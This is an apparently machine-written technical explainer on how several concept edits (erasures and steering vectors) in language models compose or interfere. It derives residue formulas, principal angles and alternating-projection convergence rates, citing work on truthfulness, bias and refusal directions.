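# Stacking Concept Edits in Language Models: When They Compose and When They Interfere

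## What is a concept edit, and what would it mean for several to compose?

A concept edit is a change to a language model's activations or weights that alters how the model represents or uses one concept, such as truthfulness, gender or the refusal of harmful requests. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and the activations are the numbers the model computes with them for each text. Researchers typically find a direction in the space of activations along which the concept varies, then delete that direction or push the activations along it. Most early work studied one edit at a time, but people who run models often want several together, for example to get more truthful answers with less gender bias and no loss of caution. Separately made edits compose if they still have their intended effects when applied to the same model.

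### The residual stream and concept directions

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their output to the stream. If x is the vector at the start of a layer, then

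y = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = y + MLP(y)

The stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer writes its negative. Each layer reads its input through a linear map, so a component can respond to one direction and ignore the directions at right angles to it. Edits work on directions because the individual coordinates have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

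The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation h as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. For a concept with unit direction u, the inner product u·h is the read-out, the amount of the concept that a later component reading along u receives. If the hypothesis held exactly and all the concept vectors were orthogonal, edits would compose, because changing one term of the sum would leave every other read-out unchanged.

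There are reasons to doubt both conditions. A model has to represent far more features than the stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, networks do this by using overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. It seems more likely to do harm in a stack of edits, because an edit that adds a vector to every activation switches its concept on whether or not the concept is relevant to the text.

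In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, so they propose that every claim should name its model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations, identified whether a disc was black or white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but whether it was "mine" or "yours" with 99 percent accuracy. The model encoded the information linearly, but in terms of whose disc it was rather than its colour. Lee and colleagues also warn that a probe can find a feature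 that the rest of the network never uses, in which case erasing it would not change the output.

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between parent and child categories lies in a subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, with a mostly different subspace for each domain.

### Estimating a direction

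The usual estimate is a difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the concept, runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

δ = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it), and u = δ/‖δ‖

The method takes little computation, and the research group EleutherAI proved a guarantee for it. If a linear predictor β·x + α guesses the concept's label better than a constant guess would, under a convex loss of the usual kind, then β·δ is greater than zero. If β·δ were zero or negative, the predictor's average score would be no higher on texts with the concept than on texts without it. Replacing all its scores with their overall average could not then make the loss worse, so a constant guess would do at least as well.

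Adding δ to an activation therefore moves the output of every such predictor in the intended direction. No other direction is guaranteed to do this, and the guarantee is useful because nobody knows which predictor, if any, the model's later layers resemble. It also follows that an edit that makes the two averages equal leaves no information about the concept that a linear predictor can use. The model's MLPs are not linear, so this guarantee does not extend to them.

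### Erasure and addition

The first basic edit is erasure, or directional ablation:

x becomes x − u(u·x)

The edit subtracts the activation's component along u. With u = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The read-out along u is then zero, the part perpendicular to u is unchanged, and applying the edit again has no effect. If a concept fills a subspace spanned by perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₖ, the edit subtracts the component along each one. These vectors span the removed subspace, and the kept subspace contains everything perpendicular to it.

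The second is addition of a steering vector v at strength a:

x becomes x + av

Addition changes the read-out along u by a(u·v), the same amount for every input, whereas erasure removes a lot from an activation with a large component along u and nothing from one with no such component. The strength a of an addition can be adjusted, and changing its sign reverses the push. Erasure always sets the component to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful after the projection, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after a direction was removed from its activations.

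An edit can act at one layer or at every layer. An addition at one layer carries through to later layers, because they only add to the residual stream. An erasure at one layer lasts until a later layer writes along the direction u again. For this reason, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied additions at a single layer and erasures at every layer.

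Either edit can also be made permanent by changing the model's parameters. Replacing each matrix W that writes to the stream with W − uuᵀW removes the component along u from every output, and therefore from the stream, which is the sum of those outputs. Arditi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to erasing at run time. An addition is a constant, so it fits into the bias terms that a layer already adds, as Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) note in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Anyone who later estimates a second concept on the altered model will be measuring activations that the first edit has already changed.

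### Where edits for bias, truthfulness and refusal came from

Bias edits predate the transformer. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that each represent one word. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and found that a single component accounted for most of the variation among them. They used this component as the gender direction, erasing it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and keeping it in words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". They treated reducing bias and preserving the embedding's usefulness as separate goals and measured each one separately.

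The truthfulness edit of Li and colleagues works on attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block. They trained a linear probe on each head using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3 percent accuracy. They then added a truthful direction at the heads with the most accurate probes while the model generated text. On Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, this raised a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Of the directions they tried, the difference in means worked best. On the base model LLaMA-7B it scored 42.3 percent, compared with 34.8 for the probe's own direction and 30.5 with no edit. Stronger edits produced more replies of "I have no comment", which are truthful but uninformative. A second probe at right angles to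 the first still did better than chance, so truthfulness too seems to occupy more than one direction.

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Later work complicates this account. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that mediate refusal, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a large component common to different kinds of refusal.

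### Why stack edits, and how to tell whether they compose

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that a deployed system has to meet several requirements at once. For example, it may have to answer in the user's language and keep the answer short. Ten optional requirements allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to train a model for each. Ten separately estimated edits would cover them all if the edits composed, and Li and colleagues needed only a few hundred labelled examples for theirs. If the edits interfere with one another, somebody has to retune or at least retest each combination.

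"Works together" can mean several things, and a single score tends to blur them. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, met the same difficulty with single concepts and set four criteria for a good concept subspace. The subspace should hold all the information about the concept and nothing else, while the space at right angles to it should hold none of that information and keep everything else. Deleting the entire activation would remove the concept perfectly and fail the last criterion completely. For stacks of edits, four tests do a comparable job:

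- Each target effect survives. Every edit changes its own read-out, and the behaviour that goes with it, as much in the stack as it does alone.
- Order does not matter. Edit A followed by edit B gives the same result as B followed by A. Additions at the same point in the network always pass, while two erasures fail unless their directions are parallel or at right angles.
- No untargeted behaviour moves. An edit for gender bias and an edit for brevity should leave refusal where it was. Since a single edit can have side effects of its own, the fair comparison is with what each edit does alone, and only the excess counts as interference.
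- General ability holds. The model still writes coherent text and scores about as well as before on broad examinations of knowledge and reasoning.

Kang and colleagues score each target separately, also score the output's relevance and coherence, and combine the scores in a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. This measure covers the first test and some of the fourth, but not side effects on untargeted behaviour.

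A stack of edits can pass one of these tests perfectly and fail another badly. Suppose truthfulness has the direction u₁ = (1, 0) and a bias has the direction u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. One edit adds u₁ to raise truthfulness by 1, and the other subtracts u₂ to lower the bias by 1. Together they add (0.4, −0.8) in either order, so the stack passes the order test. But the truthfulness read-out rises by only 0.4 and the bias read-out falls by only 0.4, because each edit cancels 60 percent of the other's effect.

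The same kind of split appears in measurements on real models, even with a single edit. After Arditi and colleagues edited the weights to erase the refusal direction, the largest model in each of the five families they studied stayed within 1.5 points of its original score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on tests of science and school mathematics. On TruthfulQA, all five lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points of accuracy. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The drop is small, but Li and colleagues measured their truthfulness edit on the same benchmark, so anyone who stacked the two edits would start with one lowering the score that the other is meant to raise.

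## What happens when one erasure follows another?

An erasure sets the read-out along its own direction to zero, but a second erasure can make that read-out nonzero again. Suppose we remove a gender direction from a model's activations and then an age direction. Unless the two directions are at right angles, the second edit subtracts a vector that lies partly along the gender direction, which gives the activation a gender read-out again. The size of this read-out follows from the definition of erasure alone, so the formula derived here holds for any activation in any model.

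### The residue of the first concept

Let u₁ and u₂ be the unit directions of the two concepts, and let c = u₁·u₂ be the cosine of the angle between them. We can assume c lies between 0 and 1, because replacing u₂ with −u₂ flips the sign of c without changing the erasure. Let r₁ = u₁·x and r₂ = u₂·x be the read-outs before any edit, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two erasures.

E₁ subtracts r₁u₁. Because u₁ has a component c along u₂, this also changes the second read-out:

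E₁x = x − r₁u₁, with read-outs 0 on u₁ and r₂ − cr₁ on u₂

E₂ then subtracts what remains along u₂:

E₂E₁x = x − r₁u₁ − (r₂ − cr₁)u₂

The read-out on u₂ is now zero. The read-out on u₁ was zero before this step, and the step changes it by −c times the amount subtracted, so it ends at

−c(r₂ − cr₁)

If c = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, and both read-outs start at 1, then u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0.5, 0.866) and x = (1, 0.577). Erasing gender first with E₁ gives (0, 0.577) and lowers the age read-out from 1 to 0.5. Erasing age with E₂ then subtracts 0.5u₂ and gives (−0.25, 0.144), with read-outs of 0 for age and −0.25 for gender. In the other order, E₂ gives (0.5, −0.289) and E₁ then gives (0, −0.289), with read-outs of 0 for gender and −0.25 for age, so the concept erased first again has the nonzero read-out.

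The residue is negative here, so a component that reads along u₁ receives a weak signal of the opposite sign. Other activations can leave a larger residue. If gender starts at 1 and age at −1, the gender read-out ends at 0.75, so the two erasures together remove only a quarter of it. If gender starts at 0 and age at 1, the gender read-out ends at −0.5, although E₂ alone would give the same result.

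The maximum size of the residue depends on the angle between the two directions. The residue equals −c(u₂ − cu₁)·x, and the vector in brackets has length √(1 − c²), so for an activation of length 1 the residue is at most c√(1 − c²). This maximum is about 0.10 when c is 0.1, and 0.43 when c is 0.5. It peaks at 0.5 when the directions are 45 degrees apart and falls to 0.14 when c is 0.99, because the first of two nearly parallel erasures removes most of what the second would remove. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, which would keep the residue below 2 percent of the activation's length. Directions for related concepts are not random, so their angle has to be measured.

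The same quantity measures how much the order matters. For every activation, the results of the two orders differ by a vector whose length is c√(1 − c²) times the length of the activation's component in the plane of u₁ and u₂. Böttcher and Spitkovsky (2026), in *The wanted extension of Fujii and Tsurumaru's formula for the spectral radius*, prove that the commutator PQ − QP of any two orthogonal projections P and Q has a spectral radius of at most 1/2. The spectral radius here is the largest factor by which the commutator can stretch a vector. They are interested in quantum mechanics, where this bound implies a known limit on correlations between distant measurements. The bound also applies to concept edits because swapping two erasures changes the result by exactly the commutator of the projections onto the removed directions.

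Taking both read-outs from the original activation and subtracting both vectors avoids choosing an order. The result is x − r₁u₁ − r₂u₂, which in the example leaves both concepts at −0.5 because the overlap is subtracted twice. Eremenko (2023) proves in *Projectors*, a short set of notes on linear algebra, that a sum of projections is a projection only if the projections are all at right angles to one another.

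### Two meanings of "erased"

After a single erasure, the activation's dot product with u is zero. The erasure also maps u to zero, so it removes any difference between two texts' activations that lay along u. A single erasure has both properties because its matrix is symmetric. The matrix E₂E₁ is generally not symmetric, because its transpose is E₁E₂, so a pair of erasures can have one property without the other.

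The first property concerns the read-out. The second concerns the signal, meaning the difference that the concept makes to the activations. If u₁ comes from a difference in means, then texts with and without concept 1 differ on average by a multiple of u₁. The first erasure sends u₁ to zero and the second has nothing left to act on:

E₂E₁u₁ = E₂0 = 0

After both edits, texts with concept 1 therefore have the same average activation as texts without it, so a linear predictor cannot use the activations to tell the two groups apart. The read-out of concept 1 still varies from text to text, but its average is the same in both groups.

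Concept 2 is the other way round. Its read-out is exactly zero, but its direction survives the pair of edits in altered form:

E₂E₁u₂ = E₂(u₂ − cu₁) = −c(u₁ − cu₂)

This vector is perpendicular to u₂ and has length c√(1 − c²). With c = 0.5 it is (−0.375, 0.217), so 43 percent of the original signal remains, pointing in a new direction. The old probe along u₂ detects nothing, but the two groups' averages still differ. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from model representations, proves that when the averages differ, some newly trained linear predictor will beat a constant guess.

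| After E₁, then E₂ | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out along its own direction | −c(r₂ − cr₁) | 0 |
| What becomes of its direction | 0 | −c(u₁ − cu₂) |
| With c = 0.5 and both read-outs starting at 1 | read-out −0.25, signal gone | read-out 0, 43 percent of the signal left |

The leftover read-out on u₁ therefore carries information about concept 2. In the running example, a one-unit difference in age along u₂ changes the gender read-out by −0.375 after both erasures, compared with +0.5 before any edit. Either erasure alone would reduce this change to zero, E₁ by removing the gender read-out and E₂ by removing the age signal. Stacking them instead passes an age signal, with its sign reversed, to components that read gender.

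Unless c is exactly zero, the second erasure destroys no information that survived the first. E₂ deletes only vectors parallel to u₂, and every output of E₁ is perpendicular to u₁. Only the zero vector is both, so E₂ never maps two different outputs of E₁ to the same place. A linear map could therefore undo E₂ on those outputs, and any linear probe that works after the first erasure has an exact counterpart that works after both. In practice, the information gets harder to recover as c approaches zero, because the second erasure multiplies what is left in the plane by c. At c = 0.01, the surviving part is a hundredth of its former size, and a probe trained with a penalty on large weights, or on activations stored at low precision, could easily miss it.

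Which meaning matters depends on the purpose of the edit. If a known component reads along u₁ and triggers some behaviour, the read-out determines whether that behaviour changes. If the aim is to stop any later computation from using a concept such as gender or race, which is one aim of *LEACE*, the signal itself must be removed, because a zero along one direction gives little assurance. A check that measures only the read-out of the most recent edit will always pass, whatever the angle between the two directions.

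Edits to the weights have the same problem. If someone erases concept 1 from each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, and later erases concept 2 from the edited matrices, each W becomes E₂E₁W. The model then applies E₁ followed by E₂, once each, to everything its layers write.

### Principal angles between subspaces

Many concepts need more than one direction, and then a single cosine no longer describes how two of them overlap. Principal angles take its place. Let the columns of B₁ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the first removed subspace, and let B₂ do the same for the second. Form the matrix

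M = B₁ᵀB₂

The entries of M are the cosines of the angles between individual basis vectors. A singular value decomposition factors M into a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the principal angles are θⱼ = arccos σⱼ. The number of principal angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace.

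Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, show that this computation gives the same angles as a more geometric definition. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on until one subspace has no dimensions left. The vectors that form these angles are the principal vectors.

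The raw cosines in M can be misleading. Suppose two research groups find the same two-dimensional subspace but use bases rotated 45 degrees from each other. All four entries of M are then 0.707 or −0.707, which would be the worst case for two single directions. But both singular values are 1, so both principal angles are zero, and the second group's erasure removes nothing more after the first.

Very small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, because the cosine hardly changes near zero. At 1 degree it is still 0.99985, so a small rounding error can make two slightly different directions look identical. Björck and Golub recommend computing small angles from their sines, which are the singular values of the part of B₂ that lies outside the first subspace.

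According to *On angles, projections and iterations* (2020), the principal angles between two subspaces determine the pair up to a rotation of both together. Any measure of the order effect that such a rotation leaves unchanged therefore depends only on the angles. One example is the greatest distance between the results of the two orders for activations of length 1. The angles between the removed subspaces also determine those between the kept subspaces, so either pair can be measured.

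### When two erasures commute

Two erasures commute if both orders give the same result for every activation. For single directions, the order effect is c√(1 − c²), which is zero only when the directions are parallel or perpendicular. The general case reduces to this one through a theorem of Paul Halmos, for which Keevash (2026) gives a short proof in *On Kahn's flow conjecture*. Any two subspaces split into directions they share, directions in one that are perpendicular to all of the other, and a set of mutually perpendicular planes. Each subspace meets each plane in a single line, and the angle between the two lines is one of the principal angles strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. Neither projection moves anything from one plane to another.

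The planes stay separate because projecting a principal vector of one subspace onto the other gives its partner multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, with no component along any other principal vector. Reich and Zalas (2023) prove this as a lemma in *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces*.

Erasing two subspaces in sequence therefore splits into independent two-direction problems, and the residue formula holds in each plane with c = cos θⱼ. Two concepts that each fill 150 dimensions, the low end of the range reported for category hierarchies, could produce up to 150 such planes. The order effect in each plane is cos θⱼ sin θⱼ, which is zero only at 0 or 90 degrees, so the two erasures commute exactly when every principal angle between the removed subspaces has one of those values. Otherwise, the order effect is largest in the plane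 whose angle is closest to 45 degrees, even if other angles are smaller.

James and Williams (2024) derive the same condition without angles in *Projection matrices and the sweep operator*, a set of notes on the algebra behind statistical models. They split each projection into a remainder and a projection M onto the part the two subspaces share, so that P = P₁ + M and Q = Q₁ + M. Multiplying M by either remainder gives zero, so PQ = P₁Q₁ + M and QP = Q₁P₁ + M, and P and Q commute exactly when P₁ and Q₁ do. The product of two commuting projections is the projection onto what their subspaces have in common. The remainders have only the zero vector in common, so if they commute, they must be at right angles. Two erasures can therefore share a direction exactly and still give the same result in either order, but not if they share it only approximately.

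This condition means that a single overlap score may not show whether the order of two erasures matters. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2026) reports principal angles between behaviours in language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It represents each behaviour, such as refusing one category of request, as a two-dimensional subspace and summarises each pair by the average squared cosine of the angles. Angles of 0 and 90 degrees score 0.5, as do two angles of 45 degrees, but the erasures commute exactly in the first case and depend on order as strongly as two erasures can in the second. The score measures how much the subspaces share, as intended, but anyone planning to stack erasures needs the separate angles.

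When two erasures commute, their product is also the joint erasure, the single projection that removes the combined span of both subspaces. Eremenko states the underlying identity. If P₁ and P₂ are commuting projections onto the removed subspaces and I is the identity matrix, then I − (I − P₁)(I − P₂) is the projection onto their combined span. The product (I − P₁)(I − P₂) applies the two erasures in sequence, so it removes exactly that span, and both concepts are erased in both senses. Two erasures that don't commute can't produce the joint erasure in one pass, because the joint erasure is a projection and a product of two projections is a projection only if they commute. Repeating the pair brings the result closer to the joint erasure, at a speed that again depends on the angles between the subspaces.

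For directions at other angles, the joint erasure has to be computed from all of them together. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, give a closed formula, which they use to find out which concepts an image classifier relies on. If the concept vectors are the columns of a matrix C, erasing all of them turns an activation z into

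z − CG⁺Cᵀz, where G = CᵀC

G holds the inner products between the concept vectors, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which exists even when some of the vectors are redundant. For two directions, the formula subtracts (r₁ − cr₂)/(1 − c²) times u₁ and (r₂ − cr₁)/(1 − c²) times u₂. In the example with c = 0.5, both amounts are 0.667, and the vector has no component left in the plane of u₁ and u₂. Applying E₁ and then E₂ subtracted 1 times u₁ and 0.5 times u₂ instead.

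A joint erasure removes both dimensions of the plane, while the sequence E₂E₁ removes only one. Removing the second dimension may not be worthwhile when the two directions are almost parallel. That dimension then lies along the small difference u₂ − cu₁, and much of this difference may be sampling error, since both directions are estimated from a limited number of texts. The joint erasure still removes the dimension completely, along with anything unrelated to either concept that the model represents there.

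## What does the theory of alternating projections say about repeated edits?

Repeating a pair of erasures removes part of what the previous pass left. In the example with gender and age directions 60 degrees apart (c = 0.5), applying E₁ and then E₂ changed the activation (1, 0.577) to (−0.25, 0.144). A second pass gives (−0.063, 0.036) and a third gives (−0.016, 0.009). The age read-out is zero after every pass, and the gender read-out, which is the first coordinate, shrinks fourfold with each further pass.

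Mathematicians call this the method of alternating projections, and their theorems give its limit and exactly how fast it converges. The theorems cover orthogonal projections in general. The consequences for concept edits below are derived from these theorems, not from experiments on language models.

### Where repetition leads

Let K₁ and K₂ be the kept subspaces of E₁ and E₂. John von Neumann proved in 1933 that alternating between two such projections converges from any starting point:

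(E₂E₁)ⁿx → Ex as n grows

Here E is the orthogonal projection onto the intersection of K₁ and K₂. Israel Halperin extended the theorem in 1962 to any finite number of subspaces, with the projections applied in a fixed cycle. An activation in the intersection has no component along any removed direction, so E is the joint erasure. Reversing the cycle changes the intermediate activations but not the limit.

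Ginat (2018), in *The Method of Alternating Projections*, illustrates the theorem with a piece of string that two paperclips divide into three sections. Folding the right end over to the left clip and sliding the right clip to the fold makes the middle and right sections equal. Folding the left end over to the right clip and sliding the left clip to the fold then makes the left and middle sections equal. As these two steps repeat, each one makes the sections that the previous step equalized unequal again, but by less each time, and the clips converge to one third and two thirds of the string's length.

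If the three lengths form a vector, each fold is an orthogonal projection. The folds remove the directions (0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0), which are 60 degrees apart, like gender and age in the example, so the error again falls to a quarter of its size each round. On a string one metre long, three rounds bring the left clip to within 1.1 centimetres of its target.

The erasures can also be applied in an irregular order. As Ginat recounts, Práger proved in 1960 that in a finite-dimensional space, such as the residual stream, any sequence of projections from a finite set converges. The limit is still the joint erasure as long as every erasure keeps recurring. Irregular sequences can fail to converge only in infinite-dimensional spaces, where Kopecká and Müller constructed an example with three subspaces in 2014.

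### The Friedrichs angle and the exact error

The speed depends on the Friedrichs angle, the smallest angle between two subspaces once their shared part is set aside. Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010), in *The Rate of Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections*, define its cosine as

c = the largest value of |x·y|, for unit vectors x in K₁ and y in K₂ that are both perpendicular to the intersection of K₁ and K₂

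The last condition matters because the kept subspaces overlap almost entirely. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, erasing one direction keeps 4,095, and two such subspaces share 4,094. Without the condition, x and y could be the same shared vector, so the angle would always be zero. The condition leaves only one line from each subspace, and both lines lie in the plane of u₁ and u₂. Each line is perpendicular to its own concept direction, so the angle between the lines equals the angle between the directions.

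The same holds for subspaces of any size, as Badea and colleagues note, so c can be computed from the small removed subspaces. For two single directions that are not parallel, c is the absolute value of their inner product. For larger subspaces, Reich and Zalas identify the Friedrichs angle with the first nonzero principal angle, so c is the largest singular value of B₁ᵀB₂ below 1. If every singular value is 0 or 1, the erasures commute and c is zero.

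After n cycles, the greatest distance between (E₂E₁)ⁿx and Ex, for activations of length 1, is exactly

c²ⁿ⁻¹

Aronszajn proved in 1950 that the error never exceeds this bound, and Kayalar and Weinert proved in 1988 that the bound is exact. The exponent is 2n − 1 because n cycles contain 2n projections, and all but the first must shrink the activation. In the plane of u₁ and u₂, each later projection moves the activation from one line onto the other, which multiplies its length by c. The first projection changes nothing if the activation already lies on the first line. Feshchenko (2019) points out in *On the optimal error bound for the first step* that raising the one-cycle error to the power n gives cⁿ, which is a valid bound but not a sharp one. At c = 0.95, it takes 90 cycles for cⁿ to fall below 0.01, but 46 cycles are enough to bring the error below that level.

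| c | Angle | Largest error after one cycle | After two cycles | Cycles until the error is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.1 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.95 | 0.857 | 46 |

The formula gives the worst-case rate. When the removed subspaces have several dimensions, the error splits into separate planes, and each cycle multiplies the error in a plane by the squared cosine of the angle between the subspaces in that plane. An activation with no component in the slowest plane therefore converges faster than this rate.

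In finite dimensions, c is always below 1, so convergence is geometric, but it can still be very slow. Suppose two concepts each span two dimensions, share one direction exactly and have their other directions 60 degrees apart. The shared direction is excluded when calculating c, so c is 0.5, and four cycles bring the error below 0.01. If sampling error then separates the two estimates of the shared direction by 1 degree, that angle becomes the Friedrichs angle, c rises to 0.99985, and the same accuracy takes about 15,000 cycles. Estimated directions rarely coincide exactly, so a value of c close to 1 may reflect sampling error around a direction that the concepts really share.

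### Distance from the limit and leftover read-outs

A large distance from the joint erasure does not always mean a large leftover read-out. After n cycles on two directions, the remaining vector is perpendicular to u₂ and has length at most c²ⁿ⁻¹. Only a fraction √(1 − c²) of it lies along u₁, so the gender read-out is at most

c²ⁿ⁻¹√(1 − c²)

For n = 1, this is the single-pass residue. At c = 0.95, one cycle can leave 95 percent of an activation's length in place, but the gender read-out is at most 30 percent of the original length. The read-out falls below 0.01 after 35 cycles, and the distance falls below 0.01 after 46.

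The angle that allows the largest read-out also falls with repetition, from 45 degrees after one cycle to 30 degrees after two and about 13 degrees after ten. The maximum read-out is 0.32 after two cycles and 0.14 after ten. Repetition quickly reduces the read-out for moderately overlapping concepts, so the largest remaining read-outs come from nearly parallel ones.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, found the same pattern when they fitted one linear model to a series of tasks and measured how much it forgot of the earlier ones. The model has more parameters than a single task can determine, and gradient descent moves it to the nearest set of parameters that fits the current task perfectly. If some set of parameters w* fits every task, this step applies an orthogonal projection to the difference between the current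 parameters and w*. The projection is I − X⁺X, where X is the task's data matrix and X⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and it has the same form as an erasure.

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the error on earlier tasks, not the distance to w*, so it corresponds to leftover read-out. They show that tasks at intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one visit, but nearly aligned tasks do after repeated visits. They also prove bounds on forgetting that hold for all angles, even when the parameters approach w* arbitrarily slowly. For concept edits, the smaller read-out bound is likewise enough when the aim is only to silence a known component.

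### The limit in one step

No one has to run these cycles, because the closed formula for the joint erasure gives the limit at once. With the concept directions as the columns of U, it is

E = I − U(UᵀU)⁺Uᵀ

For a single unit direction u, the formula reduces to the ordinary erasure x − u(u·x). *MidSteer* (2026) also derives this reduction for the pseudoinverse form.

A QR decomposition gives the same result by replacing the directions with perpendicular unit vectors that have the same span. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses this method to remove several directions at once from a language model. At each layer, it computes these vectors and subtracts the component of every token's activation along each of them.

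Ginat explains that alternating projections are useful when projecting onto each subspace is easier than projecting onto the intersection, as with some very large systems of equations. Concept edits rarely meet that condition, since UᵀU has only one row per direction. *Optimal Convergence Rates for Generalized Alternating Projections* (Fält and Giselsson, 2017) describes a faster version of the loop that overshoots at each projection. At c = 0.95, the optimal setting subtracts about 1.52 times the component, and the error is eventually multiplied by 0.52 per cycle, compared with 0.90 for ordinary alternation. But choosing that setting requires the Friedrichs angle or an estimate of it, and the joint erasure still needs only one step.

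The error formula is more useful for measuring how far a single pass falls short of the joint erasure. With n = 1 the error is c, so two erasures with c = 0.1 differ from the joint erasure by at most 10 percent of the activation's length, while two with c = 0.95 may differ by as much as 95 percent. The first pair can probably stay as it is, but the second needs a decision about what to remove.

A product of projections can also give nearly the same practical results in either order. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) compared removing bias directions shared across languages before and after removing those specific to each language. The order had little practical effect, probably because the main bias directions stayed much the same either way. The comparison covered only biases within one family of concepts, so it is weak evidence about pairs such as truthfulness and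 refusal.

### Estimation error at small angles

The angle also determines how strongly estimation error affects the joint erasure. After removing u₁, the second direction it removes is

(u₂ − cu₁)/√(1 − c²)

The division restores the difference to unit length and magnifies any estimation error in it by the same factor, 1/√(1 − c²). This factor is about 1.005 at c = 0.1, 1.15 at c = 0.5 and 3.2 at c = 0.95. If the estimate of u₂ has an error of length 0.1 perpendicular to the plane of the two concepts, the second removed direction turns by about 7 degrees at c = 0.5 and about 18 degrees at c = 0.95. If the two concept directions are 1 degree apart, it turns by about 80 degrees and is nearly perpendicular to both.

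*A residual-iteration framework for alternating projections between affine subspaces* (Thao, 2026) derives the same quantity from least squares. Alternating projections amount to gradient descent on a least-squares problem, which a pseudoinverse would solve directly. The linear map in that problem shrinks some vectors outside the intersection to √(1 − c²) of their length. Inverting the map stretches them back, along with any error in the data. When the Friedrichs angle is small, the shrinkage is severe, which both slows alternating projections and makes the direct solution sensitive to noise.

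A single pass partly avoids this sensitivity by leaving most of the uncertain direction in place, but it treats the concepts unevenly because the one erased last always ends at zero. A more even choice for two nearly parallel directions is to erase only their average, u₁ + u₂ scaled to unit length. At c = 0.95 this leaves a read-out of at most 16 percent of the activation's length on each concept, compared with up to 30 percent on gender and zero on age after E₁ and then E₂. It also removes only one direction, which is well estimated, rather than also removing a second that may be mostly noise. For larger sets of directions, the equivalent is to discard the smallest singular values of U before computing the pseudoinverse. The cut-off should depend on how accurately the researcher has estimated the directions, for example on how much they change between random halves of the data.

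### Averaging the projections

Another way to avoid choosing an order is to apply both erasures to the original activation and average the results. This subtracts half of each component:

(E₁x + E₂x)/2 = x − (r₁u₁ + r₂u₂)/2

In the example, averaging the two projections gives (0.25, 0.144), with a read-out of 0.25 on both concepts. Repeating this step also converges to the joint erasure. Reich and Zalas compare the two methods and give the largest error after k averaging steps as ((1 + c)/2)ᵏ. Averaging therefore takes 8 steps to bring the error below 0.01 at c = 0.1, 17 at c = 0.5 and 182 at c = 0.95, while alternation takes 2, 4 and 46 cycles. These counts are comparable because an averaging step and an alternation cycle each use both projections. Alternation erases perpendicular concepts in a single pass, but averaging leaves half of each read-out at every step and takes 7 steps to get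 below 0.01.

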